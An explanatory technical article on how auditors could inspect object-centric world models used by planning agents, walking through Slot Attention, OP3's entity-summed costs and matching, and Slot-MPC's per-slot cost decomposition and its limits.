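# Interpretability of object-centric world models for planning agents

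## How a planning agent predicts, and what an auditor could inspect

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change under given actions. Some robots and software agents use one to plan. Before acting, the agent runs candidate sequences of actions through the model, compares the predicted outcomes and carries out the sequence with the best one. Object-centric world models keep a separate internal state for each object in view, while other world models represent the whole scene as one vector or a grid of image patches. An agent that plans with an object-centric model is interpretable if an auditor (a person outside the system with access to its internal states) can find out what the agent predicts and why it picks one plan over another.

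The term is some decades old. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace it to a control system that Jürgen Schmidhuber described, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In their notation a world model is a probability distribution,

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ),

where aₜ is the action at time t, o an observation such as a camera image, r a reward, and s the latent state: the vector or set of vectors in which the model stores its summary of the situation. Many planners need only the first item, the next latent state.

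### One decision, from camera image to movement

Suppose a robot arm has to move a red block to a marked position on a table without disturbing a blue block. The operator supplies the goal as a photograph of the same table, with the red block on the mark and the blue block where it already stands. *Slot-MPC* (Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke, 2026) describes an object-centric planner that takes goals in this form, and the loop below follows that planner's.

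A neural network called the encoder turns the camera image into a latent state and the goal photograph into a goal latent state. The planner then proposes a sequence of arm movements, say ten of them. The world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the first movement, then uses that prediction and the second movement to predict the state after it, and so on to the end of the sequence. This chain of predicted states is called a rollout. The arm has not moved yet and no new image corrects the predictions, so an error at the second step carries into the third.

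The planner then computes a cost, a number that measures how bad the predicted outcome is. The planner in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the goal latent state. The planner compares many sequences and chooses one with a low cost, but the arm carries out only the first movement. Then the camera takes a new picture and the procedure starts again. Control engineers have used this scheme, called model predictive control (MPC), since the 1970s. Some planners, such as the one in *Back to the Features* (2025), can carry out several actions before taking a new observation.

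The cost in this set-up compares only the final predicted state with the goal, so a plan in which the arm knocks the blue block aside and later nudges it back scores as well as one that never touches it. To keep the block undisturbed throughout, the designer has to add a cost that applies at every step of the rollout. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2023) allows for such a cost by separating a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, from a guardrail objective.

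### Two ways of searching for actions

Nobody can try every sequence of ten movements, so the planner needs a way to search. A common choice is the cross-entropy method, which works by repeated sampling. With the settings of *LeWorldModel* (2026), a world model that stores the scene in a single vector, it runs as follows:

1. The planner draws 300 action sequences at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance one.
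2. The world model produces a rollout for each sequence, and the planner computes its cost.
3. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, the "elites".
4. It computes the mean and the spread of the elites, and these define the distribution for the next draw.
5. After 30 rounds of this, the mean of the last distribution becomes the plan.

One search with these settings takes 9,000 rollouts. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses fewer, with 300 candidates, 10 elites and 15 rounds on one robotics dataset, and a single round of 120 candidates on another. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) had already applied the method to learned latent states, using predicted reward instead of distance to a goal. The method becomes harder to apply as the number of action dimensions grows.

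An auditor who wants to know why the arm went left and not right needs the rejected candidates as well as the winner, and unless someone logs them they vanish when the search ends. There is also a wrinkle in the last step. The mean is an average of the elites, and the model may never have produced a rollout for that exact sequence. To see the future that goes with the executed plan, the auditor has to run the mean through the model once more. (The planner in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* avoids this, because it executes the first action of the best sampled sequence.)

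The alternative to sampling is gradient descent through the model. A neural world model is differentiable, which means that the planner can compute how the cost would change if any single action changed slightly. It starts from one action sequence a and repeatedly applies

a ← a − η ∇J(a),

where J is the cost, ∇J(a) the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and η a small step size. Spieler and colleagues compared this with MPPI, a relative of the cross-entropy method that gives the cheapest candidates more weight in the average. On tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated exercises for robot arms, one planning step took about 0.4 seconds with gradient descent and 4.2 seconds with MPPI. On a button-pressing task the gradient version succeeded in 64% of episodes and the sampling version in 4%. Their guess is that sampling feeds the model action sequences unlike anything in its training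 data, where its predictions are poor. This fits a more general hazard that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, describe: a search for low cost can favour precisely those actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

The plan that gradient descent finds depends on where it starts. Spieler and colleagues' planner starts from actions suggested by a separate policy network, which learned to imitate expert demonstrations. Some of what the arm does may therefore come from the policy rather than the cost function.

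### What the latent state looks like

How much of this an auditor can follow depends a good deal on the form of the latent state. A single-vector model stores the whole table in one vector, commonly a few hundred numbers long. The layout doesn't reserve any of those numbers for the red block, and information about its position may be spread across all of them.

A patch-based model keeps one vector for each patch of the image. DINO-WM, the patch-based planner that Spieler and colleagues used for comparison, has 196 patches with 384 numbers each, or 75,264 in all. The auditor knows which part of the image each vector represents, but not which object. The red block might cover parts of six patches, all of which also show some of the table. Single-vector and patch-based models are both scene-level models, meaning world models without object slots.

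Object-centric models use slots, a fixed number of latent vectors that are each meant to hold one object or the background. Slot-MPC has four slots of 128 numbers, so the table scene could have one slot each for the arm, the red block, the blue block and the background. Those 512 numbers are about 99% fewer than DINO-WM uses, which is one reason Slot-MPC plans so much faster. DINO-WM needed about 144 seconds for a planning step on the same hardware. Slots are useful to an auditor because they divide the numbers by object, with 128 for the red block and another 128 for the blue one. Their compactness is not the benefit, since a large single vector is about the same size.

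The partition helps only to the extent that it is correct. A well-bound slot holds one whole object and nothing else, and keeps holding it over time. A slot may instead hold two blocks or half of one, and the failure is not visible in the raw numbers. In their comparison of model families, Wang and colleagues warn that compact latent states may compress away information about hazards or make it hard to audit. They also warn that object-centric models may miss rare objects and objects hidden behind something else.

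### How Slot Attention fills the slots

The network that turns an image or video frame into slots is a slot encoder. Slot-MPC and many others build theirs around Slot Attention, a module that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced. An ordinary image network first produces a feature vector for each location in the image. The slots begin as random draws from one shared Gaussian distribution. The module then computes a score Mᵢⱼ for how well location i matches slot j (the dot product of a learned projection of each, divided by the square root of their length) and converts the scores into attention weights with a softmax:

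attnᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so each location has exactly one unit of attention to divide among them. If a location on the red block has scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0 for the four slots, the weights are about 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, and the first slot gets nearly all of that location's attention. A slot can gain weight at a location only if other slots lose it, which is what researchers mean when they say that slots compete. If the softmax ran over locations instead, two slots could both attend fully to the red block, and no slot would have to attend to the blue one.

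Each slot then receives the weighted mean of the features at all locations, using its own attention weights. A small recurrent network combines this mean with the slot's previous contents. The cycle repeats three times in the original training set-up. *When Slots Compete* (2026) compares the procedure to a learned form of soft k-means clustering, with the slots as the moving cluster centres. For video, the encoder in Slot-MPC starts each frame from the previous frame's slots, so a slot that held the red block is more likely to keep holding it.

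In the object-discovery experiments of Locatello and colleagues, the network learned to group parts of an image into objects without any object labels. Its only training signal was the error in reconstructing the image. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-rendered scenes with up to six simple shapes, its object outlines scored 98.8 for agreement with the true outlines, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. But this grouping is not guaranteed, and in one of five training runs on another dataset, the slots divided the image into stripes.

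Slots also have no fixed order. Shuffling the initial slots shuffles the output in the same way, and the red block may be in slot 2 for the current image and slot 4 for the goal photograph. An object-wise cost adds up one term for each matched pair of predicted and goal slots, so the planner must first decide which slots to pair, a step called slot matching. Spieler and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance.

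### From a slot back to a picture

A slot is still a list of 128 numbers, and a person cannot look at it. For that one needs a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into images. The usual slot decoder handles one slot at a time. It copies the slot's vector to every position on a grid and adds a code for each position. A convolutional network, the same one for every slot, then outputs four values for each pixel: three for colour and one for a mask. A second softmax over the slots turns the mask values at each pixel into shares that add up to one. The full picture is the sum of the slots' pictures, each weighted by its mask:

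image = Σₙ (pictureₙ × maskₙ).

The auditor gets one picture and one mask per slot. The mask for the red block's slot should be bright inside the block's outline and dark elsewhere. If it is bright over both blocks, that suggests the slot is not well-bound. The decoder also works on predicted slots, so the auditor can view a sequence of images showing where the model predicts each object will be over the next ten movements.

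The planner in Slot-MPC does not use the decoded images, which are for training and human viewing. Its main planning cost compares slot vectors directly, so it can include differences that the decoder does not render. Locatello and colleagues recommended inspecting the attention masks to check whether slots had specialised in unwanted ways, but they thought more work was needed before attention weights could explain a network's predictions.

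### Why anyone would audit a planner's model

Inspecting predictions matters in practice because a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong action. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot that approaches an obstacle hidden from its camera. If the latent state loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path. The planner may then select that path, and a delay in execution may leave too little time to stop. The robot can crash even if the search and the cost function both work as designed, so testing only those parts would miss the fault. A record of the latent state and the rollout might reveal it. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) calls for logs of state assumptions, predicted futures and blocked actions, in addition to what existing safety standards require. It also warns that plausible visualisations can lead people to trust a system too much,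 which is a reason for caution when a decoder produces convincing images.

Some researchers hope that the design of such agents could make them easier to control. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sketches an agent with six modules, including a world model and an explicit cost module. The cost module outputs one number, the agent's predicted "discomfort". It combines an intrinsic cost, which the designers hard-wire and training cannot alter, with a critic, which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. Another module, the actor, searches for the action sequence with the lowest estimated cost and outputs its first action, much as in MPC. AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded in 2026, still describes its goal as planning with world models "subject to safety guardrails".

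When the objective has its own module, an auditor knows where to look for it. But the cost module takes latent states as input, so a hard-wired rule against moving the blue block needs something in the latent state that reliably represents the blue block. In a single-vector model, the designer would probably have to train a detector for the block, and the rule would be only as reliable as the detector. A well-bound slot would already represent the block. This seems to be the best safety argument for object-centric models, if slots turn out to be well-bound in practice.

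*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety guarantees that go beyond inspection. Its scheme has a world model, a safety specification that mathematically defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. Such a proof is of little use if the world model is wrong, so the paper recommends making the model interpretable where possible, and its relevant aspects auditable or monitorable while the system runs. It also ranks approaches by the safety each would give, with a trained black-box simulator at level 1 of 5 and a set of probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited at level 3. A slot-based model seems to belong near level 1, because the network that predicts how its slots move is as opaque as any other, even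 though the slots may correspond to objects. The verifier uses the world model in this scheme, and the agent need not plan with it, so auditing a planner's own model is a more modest exercise.

Interest in the idea has continued, sometimes in a different form. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but acknowledges that some of the approaches remain hard to carry out. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn models open to formal analysis from the start. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann restated the aims of a British government research programme that grew out of the same line of thought. The programme now considers early international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely, and has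 moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for formal modelling and proof. It still plans for run-time monitoring, which checks whether incoming observations agree with the mathematical model of the environment. Ammann also expects that as machines do more of the proving, human auditors will have to concentrate on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Those assumptions include what a planner's latent state leaves out.

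### Four questions for an auditor

For the planners in the following sections, an audit comes down to four questions:

1. Can the auditor say what each latent refers to? On the table this means knowing that a given slot is the red block, all of it, at every step of the rollout. For a single vector the question may have no answer.
2. Can the auditor read the prediction for each object, for instance where the model places the blue block after ten movements?
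3. Can the auditor assign the cost to objects? If the planner rejected a plan, the auditor would like to know whether the red block fell short of the mark or the blue block ended up out of place.
4. Did the thing the auditor read actually determine the action?

When a world model has no decoder, or a poor one, researchers usually read its predictions with a probe, a small model trained to recover a known quantity, such as a position, from a latent state. To build one for the blue block, a researcher collects latent states for simulated scenes in which the block's true position is recorded, then fits a model as simple as a linear regression to predict position from latent state, leaving the world model unchanged. If the probe does well on scenes it has not seen, the information is in the latent state, but the planner may not use it. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under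 Sufficiency Constraints*, considers it a mistake to treat probe results as evidence about planning, because a latent state can support accurate predictions and still lack distinctions that matter for choosing actions.

The reverse error is to accept an explanation because it is readable, even though it is not faithful, meaning that it does not name what determined the decision. Suppose the arm swings in a wide arc around the blue block. A probe reads the block's position to the millimetre, the decoded rollout shows the block standing still, and the auditor reports that the arm made the detour to avoid hitting it. This report could be wrong even though every reading is accurate. Suppose the policy behind the starting plan learned from demonstrations that all contained such an arc because a lamp used to stand on the table. The arm would then have swung wide over an empty table as well. To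 check, the auditor can remove the blue block from the latent state, rerun the search with the same starting plan and random draws, and see whether the arc disappears. With slots, this edit only requires replacing one vector, provided that the vector holds the blue block and nothing else.

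## OP3: a planning cost summed over entities

An auditor can assign a plan's cost to objects only if the planner computes the cost from objects. *Entity Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced OP3 (object-centric perception, prediction and planning), an early planner that did this with units learned from raw images. OP3 predates Slot Attention, but its latent state also consists of slots, which its developers call entities. They designed it to handle new arrangements of objects and did not explicitly explore interpretability, so any use it has for auditors is a by-product.

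OP3 shares part of its design with an earlier planner, O2P2, which Janner, Levine and colleagues described in *Reasoning About Physical Interactions with Object-Oriented Prediction and Planning* (2018). O2P2 also has one vector per object and compares each newly placed block with the nearest object in the goal. But it needs the outline of every object in the image as an input, whereas OP3 has to find the objects itself.

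### The same function for every entity

OP3 uses one neural network, d, to predict the next state of every entity. In simplified form, the prediction for entity k is

H′ₖ = d(Hₖ, A, Σᵢ≠ₖ dₒₒ(Hᵢ, Hₖ)),

where Hₖ is the entity's current state, A is the action, and dₒₒ is a second network that computes how entity i affects entity k. If the arm drops the red block onto the blue one, dₒₒ estimates the blue block's effect on the red block and, separately, the red block's effect on the blue one. The model adds up all the effects on a given block, and d combines the total with the block's own motion and the effect of the action. Seven entities form 42 ordered pairs, and the same dₒₒ handles them all. The number of weights to learn therefore does not grow with the number of objects, which helps to explain how OP3 could train on scenes of at most five blocks and then build towers of up to nine.

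Because the same weights process every entity, an auditor's test of how the model predicts a falling cube in entity 2 also holds for the same cube in entity 5. In *Object Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the work, Veerapaneni, Co-Reyes and colleagues compute each pairwise effect as a vector multiplied by a single number between 0 and 1. An auditor could list those numbers to see which objects influence the red block in the model's predictions. The list would need careful interpretation, since a small number can multiply a large vector, and Veerapaneni and colleagues did not test this use of the numbers.

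OP3 estimates its entities by repeated correction. It starts with a random guess for each entity, decodes the guesses into a picture and compares the picture with the camera image. A refinement network uses the error to adjust every entity, and the cycle repeats, four times for the first image in one illustrated run. For the next image, OP3 starts from its prediction of where the entities should be after the action and corrects it with two more rounds of refinement. As in Slot-MPC, this carry-over helps each entity keep representing the same object. In the same run, OP3 predicted the appearance of a green block that had been partly hidden one step earlier.

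Each entity is a probability distribution, with a mean and a variance for each of its numbers. In the workshop version, the dynamics network predicts only the means and copies the variances from the previous step. However far ahead the model predicts, a block's variances stay what they were at the last real image. The variances in a rollout therefore don't measure the model's uncertainty about the future.

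### Nearest matching can hide a misplaced block

OP3 searches for actions with the cross-entropy method. To score a rollout, it infers a set of entities from the goal photograph and compares them with the predicted ones:

C = Σₐ min_b c(a, b).

Here a runs over the goal entities, b runs over the predicted entities, and c is a distance between two entities. The planner pairs each goal entity with the closest predicted entity and adds up the distances. The sum has one term per goal entity, so an auditor can see how much each one contributed. For sets of points, this sum is called the Chamfer distance. Bakshi, Indyk and colleagues explain in *A Near-Linear Time Algorithm for the Chamfer Distance* (2023) that it often replaces distances that require a one-to-one pairing of all the points, because it takes less computation.

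The weakness is that two goal entities can share one predicted entity. Take the table with the red block, the blue block and the arm, and suppose that a rollout ends with three predicted entities, P1, P2 and P3, at these (invented) distances from the goals:

| Goal entity | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red block | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Blue block | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Arm | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

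The nearest prediction to the red goal is P1, at 0.1, and the nearest to the arm goal is P3, at 0.2. The nearest to the blue goal is P1 again, at 0.3, because P1 is the red block and its target is right beside the blue block's target. The total of 0.6 leaves out P2, the blue block, which is still 0.8 from its target, so the scene looks closer to the goal than it is.

With one-to-one matching, each prediction can be matched to only one goal. The smallest total, 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.1, comes from pairing red with P1, blue with P2 and the arm with P3. The blue term is now the largest, so the auditor can see that the blue object is out of place.

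The choice of matching can also change the plan. Suppose a second plan brings each object close to its own goal, with distances of 0.2 for the red block, 0.25 for the blue block and 0.2 for the arm, and no other object is closer to any of these goals. This plan costs 0.65 under both rules. With nearest matching, the planner would still choose the first plan, which costs 0.6 but leaves the blue block far from its goal. One-to-one matching gives the second plan a much lower cost than the first. Nearest matching also gives the planner no reason to start moving the blue block, since reducing its distance to the goal from 0.8 to 0.5 leaves the total at 0.6.

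An auditor who reports a blue term of 0.3 for the first plan is right about what determined the decision, because that number entered the cost. It would be a mistake to read it as the blue block's distance from its target, and logging which prediction each term used helps prevent that mistake. An appendix to *Approximate Algorithms for Chamfer Distance Under Translation* (2026) states that the nearest-matching total is never higher than the one-to-one total, and that the two are equal if no point is used twice. So if the log shows no repeats, sharing has left nothing out of the cost. If it shows a repeat, the gap between the two totals (0.5 in the example) indicates how much is missing.

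Later designs handle the problem in different ways. Slot-MPC, by Spieler and colleagues, uses Hungarian matching, which prevents entities from sharing a match. *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels* (Haramati, Daniel and Tamar, 2024) keeps a form of nearest matching in the reward for a learned policy, but reweights the terms when several entities map to the same one.

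An advantage of nearest matching is that it tolerates inconsistent segmentation. Suppose OP3 splits the red block between two entities in the goal photograph but represents it as one entity in the rollout. Both halves can then pair with the whole block. One-to-one matching would force one half to pair with something unrelated, and the auditor would see a large cost for a block that is in the right place.

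### What the distance compares

The distance c deserves as much attention as the matching. Veerapaneni and colleagues compute it from decoded images, using the picture and mask of each entity. For their first task they take the ordinary pixel distance between the two masked pictures. For their second task they use a measure of overlap:

c = 1 − (pixels where both masks are present and the colours are close) / (pixels where either mask is present).

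They made the change because the pixel distance could give a low cost to a block of the wrong colour in the right place. With the overlap measure, the red block in the example above would not be mistaken for the blue one, because their colours are so different. But two entities that do not overlap have a distance of 1 whether the block is just beside its target or at the far end of the table, so the auditor cannot tell from the cost alone how far away it is.

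Still, computing the cost from decoded images makes it easier to inspect, because an auditor can look at the images being compared. This is not possible with the slot-vector cost in Slot-MPC.

A planner published in the same month as OP3 has a cost that is easier to read. Ye, Gandhi and colleagues (2019), in *Object-centric Forward Modeling for Model Predictive Control*, represent each object by a location b and a feature vector f for its appearance, and their cost is

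C = Σₙ (‖bₙ − bₙᵍ‖² + λ‖fₙ − fₙᵍ‖²),

where g marks the goal and λ sets the weight of appearance. An auditor could see whether a block is in the wrong place or merely looks wrong, perhaps because it has turned. There is no matching step either, because the planner knows from the start which object is which. The price is supervision. Training requires the location of every object, and for their real robot the researchers labelled about 30 images by hand to train a segmentation network.

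### The greedy cost in the stacking experiments

OP3's best-known result does not come from the summed cost. In the single-step stacking task, each action drops one new block, and the planner scores a candidate action by the single closest pair of goal and predicted entities:

C = min over all a and b of c(a, b).

In the example, this cost is 0.1, from matching the red goal with P1. The blue block and the arm do not contribute to it. After the action, the planner removes the matched goal from its list and continues with the remaining goals.

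The record of a whole build would then read like a checklist, with one drop for the red block, the next for the blue block and so on. An auditor could clearly see from it why the planner dropped each block where it did. But the record omits side effects. If the second drop knocks the red block off the tower, the cost does not rise, because the red goal is no longer on the list. Veerapaneni and colleagues warn that the greedy cost may not work in general for multi-step planning, for which they use the sum.

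### Block towers

The stacking task comes from Janner and colleagues. The planner receives an image of a finished tower and has to reproduce the tower in a physics simulator. Its training data are 60,000 examples of a block falling onto a surface with a few other blocks on it, and none shows deliberate tower building. The test set has 110 goal images, including bridges and pyramids. A tower counts as correct only if every block is close enough to the target in position, shape and colour.

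OP3 built 82% of the towers correctly, compared with 76% for O2P2 and 24% for SAVP. SAVP (stochastic adversarial video prediction) predicts whole video frames without dividing them into objects, and the planner compares its predictions with the goal pixel by pixel. O2P2 was given the true object outlines, so OP3 did at least as well with less information. OP3's lead over O2P2 is about seven towers out of 110, and the workshop version describes the two as comparable, which seems the safer reading.

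The gap between OP3 and SAVP is much larger, but they differ in both the model and the cost. Other experiments help separate the effects of the two. Janner and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator, so every prediction was correct. The planner built 71% of the towers with a pixel cost and 92% with a cost that used object outlines. The pixel cost often led the planner to drop one large block where the goal had several small ones, because the large block covered the same area of the image.

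Accuracy also depends on the model's structure. In the workshop version, a basic form of OP3 reached 70%. Accuracy fell to 2.7% when Veerapaneni and colleagues replaced the shared prediction function with an ordinary network that took in all the entities at once, and to 7.3% when they used a single entity for the whole scene.

In a harder task, the blocks are already on the table and the planner has to pick them up and put them down, sometimes moving one out of the way first. The planner uses the summed cost for this task. An action picks up a block only if its pick-up position falls within the block's outline, and random positions rarely do because blocks cover little of the scene. OP3 was therefore also tried with a second set of actions, in which the planner chooses an entity instead of pick-up coordinates and OP3 works out where that entity is.

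| Blocks | SAVP, coordinates | OP3, coordinates | OP3, entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 73% | 91% |
| 2 | 28% | 55% | 80% |
| 3 | 28% | 41% | 55% |

Choosing actions by entity adds 18, 25 and 14 percentage points. It improves the search, because the planner no longer wastes most of its candidates on empty table. SAVP has no entities and could not use these actions, so it is fairer to compare the two models when both use coordinates. OP3's lead is smaller in that comparison.

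Entity-based actions also make plans easier to audit. A plan such as "pick up entity 3 and place it at this position" refers directly to an object, while a pair of coordinates has to be looked up in the image. But if entity 3 represents two blocks, an auditor can't tell from the plan which one the arm will grasp.

All these percentages measure how well the planner builds towers. No experiment tested whether a person could use the planner's entities to predict its actions or explain its failures. A planner could reach 82% even with entities that an auditor would find confusing, as long as the cost ranked the candidate actions in a useful order.

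The best evidence on the entities themselves comes from a later, independent test by Weis, Chitta and colleagues (2020). *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* measured the share of objects a model followed for at least 80% of their time in the video. On videos of up to four plainly coloured shapes, OP3 followed 96% of objects for that long, the best result of any model tested. The figure fell to 16% when the same shapes had photographic textures and appeared on a moving textured background. OP3 also relied heavily on colour to tell objects apart, and it tended to split objects over several entities when there were more entities than objects. Training eventually broke down in every run, often just after the model had reached its best performance.

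On the whole, this is encouraging for audits of simple block scenes and discouraging for most others. The tendency to split objects is a particular problem because an auditor can't assume a spare entity is empty.

### Robot videos, and what counts as an object

The OP3 paper also applies the model to videos of a real robot arm moving towels and other soft or jointed objects. It compares OP3 with IODINE, the method from which OP3 takes its refinement procedure. At first both methods grouped the image by colour, and OP3 put the towel, the arm and the dark edges of the container into one entity. Once the arm had moved, OP3 separated the arm, the object and the background. IODINE did not separate them, because it was run on each frame separately and could not use the movement.

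Movement should help OP3 separate objects. If an entity contains both the arm and the towel, the model will predict that they move together, and that prediction will be wrong when only the arm moves. But the evidence is a handful of pictures, without a score. The workshop version describes the predictions as "blurry" and reports that OP3 beats IODINE only in some cases. Motion also wasn't enough for OP3 to pick out the objects in the textured videos of Weis and colleagues, though people can easily do so.

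OP3 was not used for planning on the robot videos, and it is unclear whether the summed cost would have worked on them. In the workshop version, OP3 infers the current entities from a sequence of frames, but uses IODINE to infer the goal entities from a single image. If the arm and the towel can be told apart only once they move, the goal image would probably yield one entity for both, while the rollout would have two. The cost would then compare an entity for the towel with one that combines the towel and the arm. This problem hardly arises in the block tasks, because colour is enough to tell the objects apart.

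The paper gives a more basic reason why images alone may not determine what counts as an object, which is that the answer depends on the agent's goals. A stack of two blocks might as well be one object for a robot that clears a table, but it is two for a robot that has to put the upper block somewhere else. Haramati and colleagues similarly note that an object's colour may matter only if the goal depends on it.

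OP3 only partly implements this idea. It infers entities from images and actions but not from the goal, so it would divide the stack the same way for both robots. When the task did matter, the developers adjusted the planner by hand, for example by replacing the distance function when colour became important.

Whether an entity is correct depends on the task. Representing a stack of blocks as one entity is a fault if the robot has to unstack them, but harmless if it only has to clear the table. The auditor's purpose may also differ from the agent's. Someone who wants to make sure that the upper block does not fall needs the model to represent it as a separate object, even if the agent's task doesn't require this. The planner's success at its own task doesn't guarantee that the model does so.

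## Slot-MPC: how much of a decision the object-wise cost explains

In OP3's summed cost, two goal entities can match the same predicted entity. Slot-MPC, the planner by Spieler and colleagues, prevents this by pairing slots one to one, and its cost divides among objects about as cleanly as a planning cost can. This makes it a good case for asking how much of a decision such a division explains. The ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component at a time) are somewhat disappointing for an auditor, because a separate network proposes the actions before the cost influences them.

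### From two images to a movement

Slot-MPC has three learned parts, trained one after another without a reward signal. The slot encoder is SAVi, a version of Slot Attention for video. For each task, it learns from 9,000 recordings of a simulated arm moving at random. It refines the slots three times on the first frame and once on each later frame.

The predictor is a transformer, a network that can use information from all its input vectors to update each one. It adds an encoding of the action to every slot and outputs the slots for the next time step. Since all four slots receive the same action encoding, the predictor has to learn from the recordings that an action moves the arm directly and moves a button only when the arm touches it.

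The policy network imitates expert demonstrations, 200 for each Meta-World task and 1,800 for each of the harder tasks. It takes in the current slots, but not the goal image, and outputs one action.

In Button Press, a Meta-World task, the operator supplies a picture of the pressed button, and SAVi turns it into four goal slots. The policy proposes an action from the current slots, the predictor computes the resulting slots, and the policy proposes the next action from those. The rollout ends after eight such steps. The planner then pairs the final predicted slots with the goal slots, computes the cost and adjusts all eight actions by gradient descent, with a step size of 0.001. It makes three adjustments before the arm executes the first action.

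### One term per goal slot

With Hungarian matching, the cost of an action sequence a is

J(a) = min over π of Σₖ ‖ŝ_π(k)(a) − gₖ‖²,

where gₖ is goal slot k, π is a one-to-one pairing, and ŝ_π(k)(a) is the predicted slot that the pairing assigns to that goal slot. Once the pairing is fixed, the cost is a plain sum of four terms with nothing left over. If the arm contributes 0.4, the button 3.1, the background 0.1 and a spare slot nothing, the total is 3.6.

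The split also extends to the actions, which is probably more useful. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so each adjustment divides by slot as well. If cₖ is the term for goal slot k, the plan after three adjustments is

a₃ = a₀ − η Σᵢ Σₖ ∇cₖ(aᵢ), with i = 0, 1, 2,

apart from any clipping of actions to their allowed range. An auditor could report that the button's term pushed the first action 0.05 to the left and the arm's term pushed it 0.02 back. A planner based on the cross-entropy method offers nothing comparable, since it averages whole action sequences. But the formula also contains a₀, the policy's proposal, and the cost terms do not explain that part.

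Slots influence one another inside the predictor, so a large button term shows where the mismatch is but not what caused it. For example, the model may have predicted the arm poorly, so that the arm misses the button in the rollout. The best pairing can also change from one adjustment to the next, or between two plans, so the auditor needs to log it each time.

### Names matter more than the sum

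Costs that are not object-wise can also split exactly into terms. The squared distance between two vectors, for example, is a sum with one term for each number in the vector. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) lists the costs of several planners, including DINO-WM's patch-based cost. That cost is an average of squared distances over patches, so it splits exactly into 196 terms, as Slot-MPC's cost splits into four.

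The terms differ in whether a person can say what they refer to. The individual numbers in a single vector have no settled meaning, because rotating the latent space would leave the total distance unchanged but spread it differently over the numbers. Each patch corresponds to a place in the image, but a misplaced block creates differences both in the patches where the model predicts the block and in those where the goal image shows it. The auditor has to work out that these terms concern one object.

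A well-bound slot gives one cost term that stays with the object wherever it moves. The system identifies the slot only by an index, such as slot 3, and the auditor names it "button" after decoding it and seeing a button. If slot 3 holds the button and half the arm, that name is wrong, even though the four terms still add up exactly to the total cost.

One-to-one matching can still pair the wrong objects. Suppose the goal image shows the red and blue blocks with their positions swapped. Each slot vector reflects both colour and position. If position differences add more to the cost than colour differences, the lowest-cost pairing matches the red block with the goal's blue block, because they are in the same place. The cost is then fairly low before the arm has moved, and most of it comes from a colour difference that no movement can remove. The planner in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* avoids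 matching. It uses a slot encoder trained to keep each object in the same slot over time, and compares slot 1 with slot 1. This prevents bad pairings as long as the encoder also keeps the same order in the goal image.

### What a cost term leaves out

An auditor can't convert a button term of 3.1 to millimetres or safely compare it with an arm term of 0.4. A theorem in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) helps explain why. If a world model's predictions are perfect, they remain perfect when its latent space is stretched in one direction, provided the encoder and predictor both account for the stretch. The distances change, however, and for nearly any two goals a suitable stretch can reverse which one is closer. The theorem concerns whole latent states, but the argument seems to carry over to slots. Applying the same stretch to every slot could make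 the button's mismatch larger or smaller than the arm's without changing any prediction. The terms are therefore weak evidence of how far each object is from its target, even though they are the true components of this planner's cost.

Whether a task succeeds, however, can depend on centimetres. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, studied a stacking task in which the robot's hand must end within 2 cm of its goal position. A linear probe on LeWorldModel's latent state had a median error of 3.2 cm for the hand, and the features of three pretrained image encoders gave errors between 2.1 and 4.0 cm. None of these models uses slots, so the figures do not transfer directly to Slot-MPC, but it fails in a similar way. On the Meta-World tasks, the arm often gets visually close to the goal but doesn't push the button all the way, or it slips off the lever. The button's term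 in the cost is presumably small in those episodes, even though the task has failed.

Better readability would not necessarily fix this. When Hara and Suzuki added the hand's position to the training targets, the probe's error fell to 0.14 cm, but supervising the hand alone did not raise the success rate on stacking. Supervising both the hand and the object raised it from 30% to about 35%.

The terms also mix an object's position with its appearance. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) notes that standard Slot Attention tends to entangle an object's identity with its position, size and rotation. The auditor cannot tell from a large button term whether the button is in the wrong place or only its shading has changed. The 2019 planner by Ye and colleagues avoided this by storing location and appearance separately, though this required labelled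 object positions.

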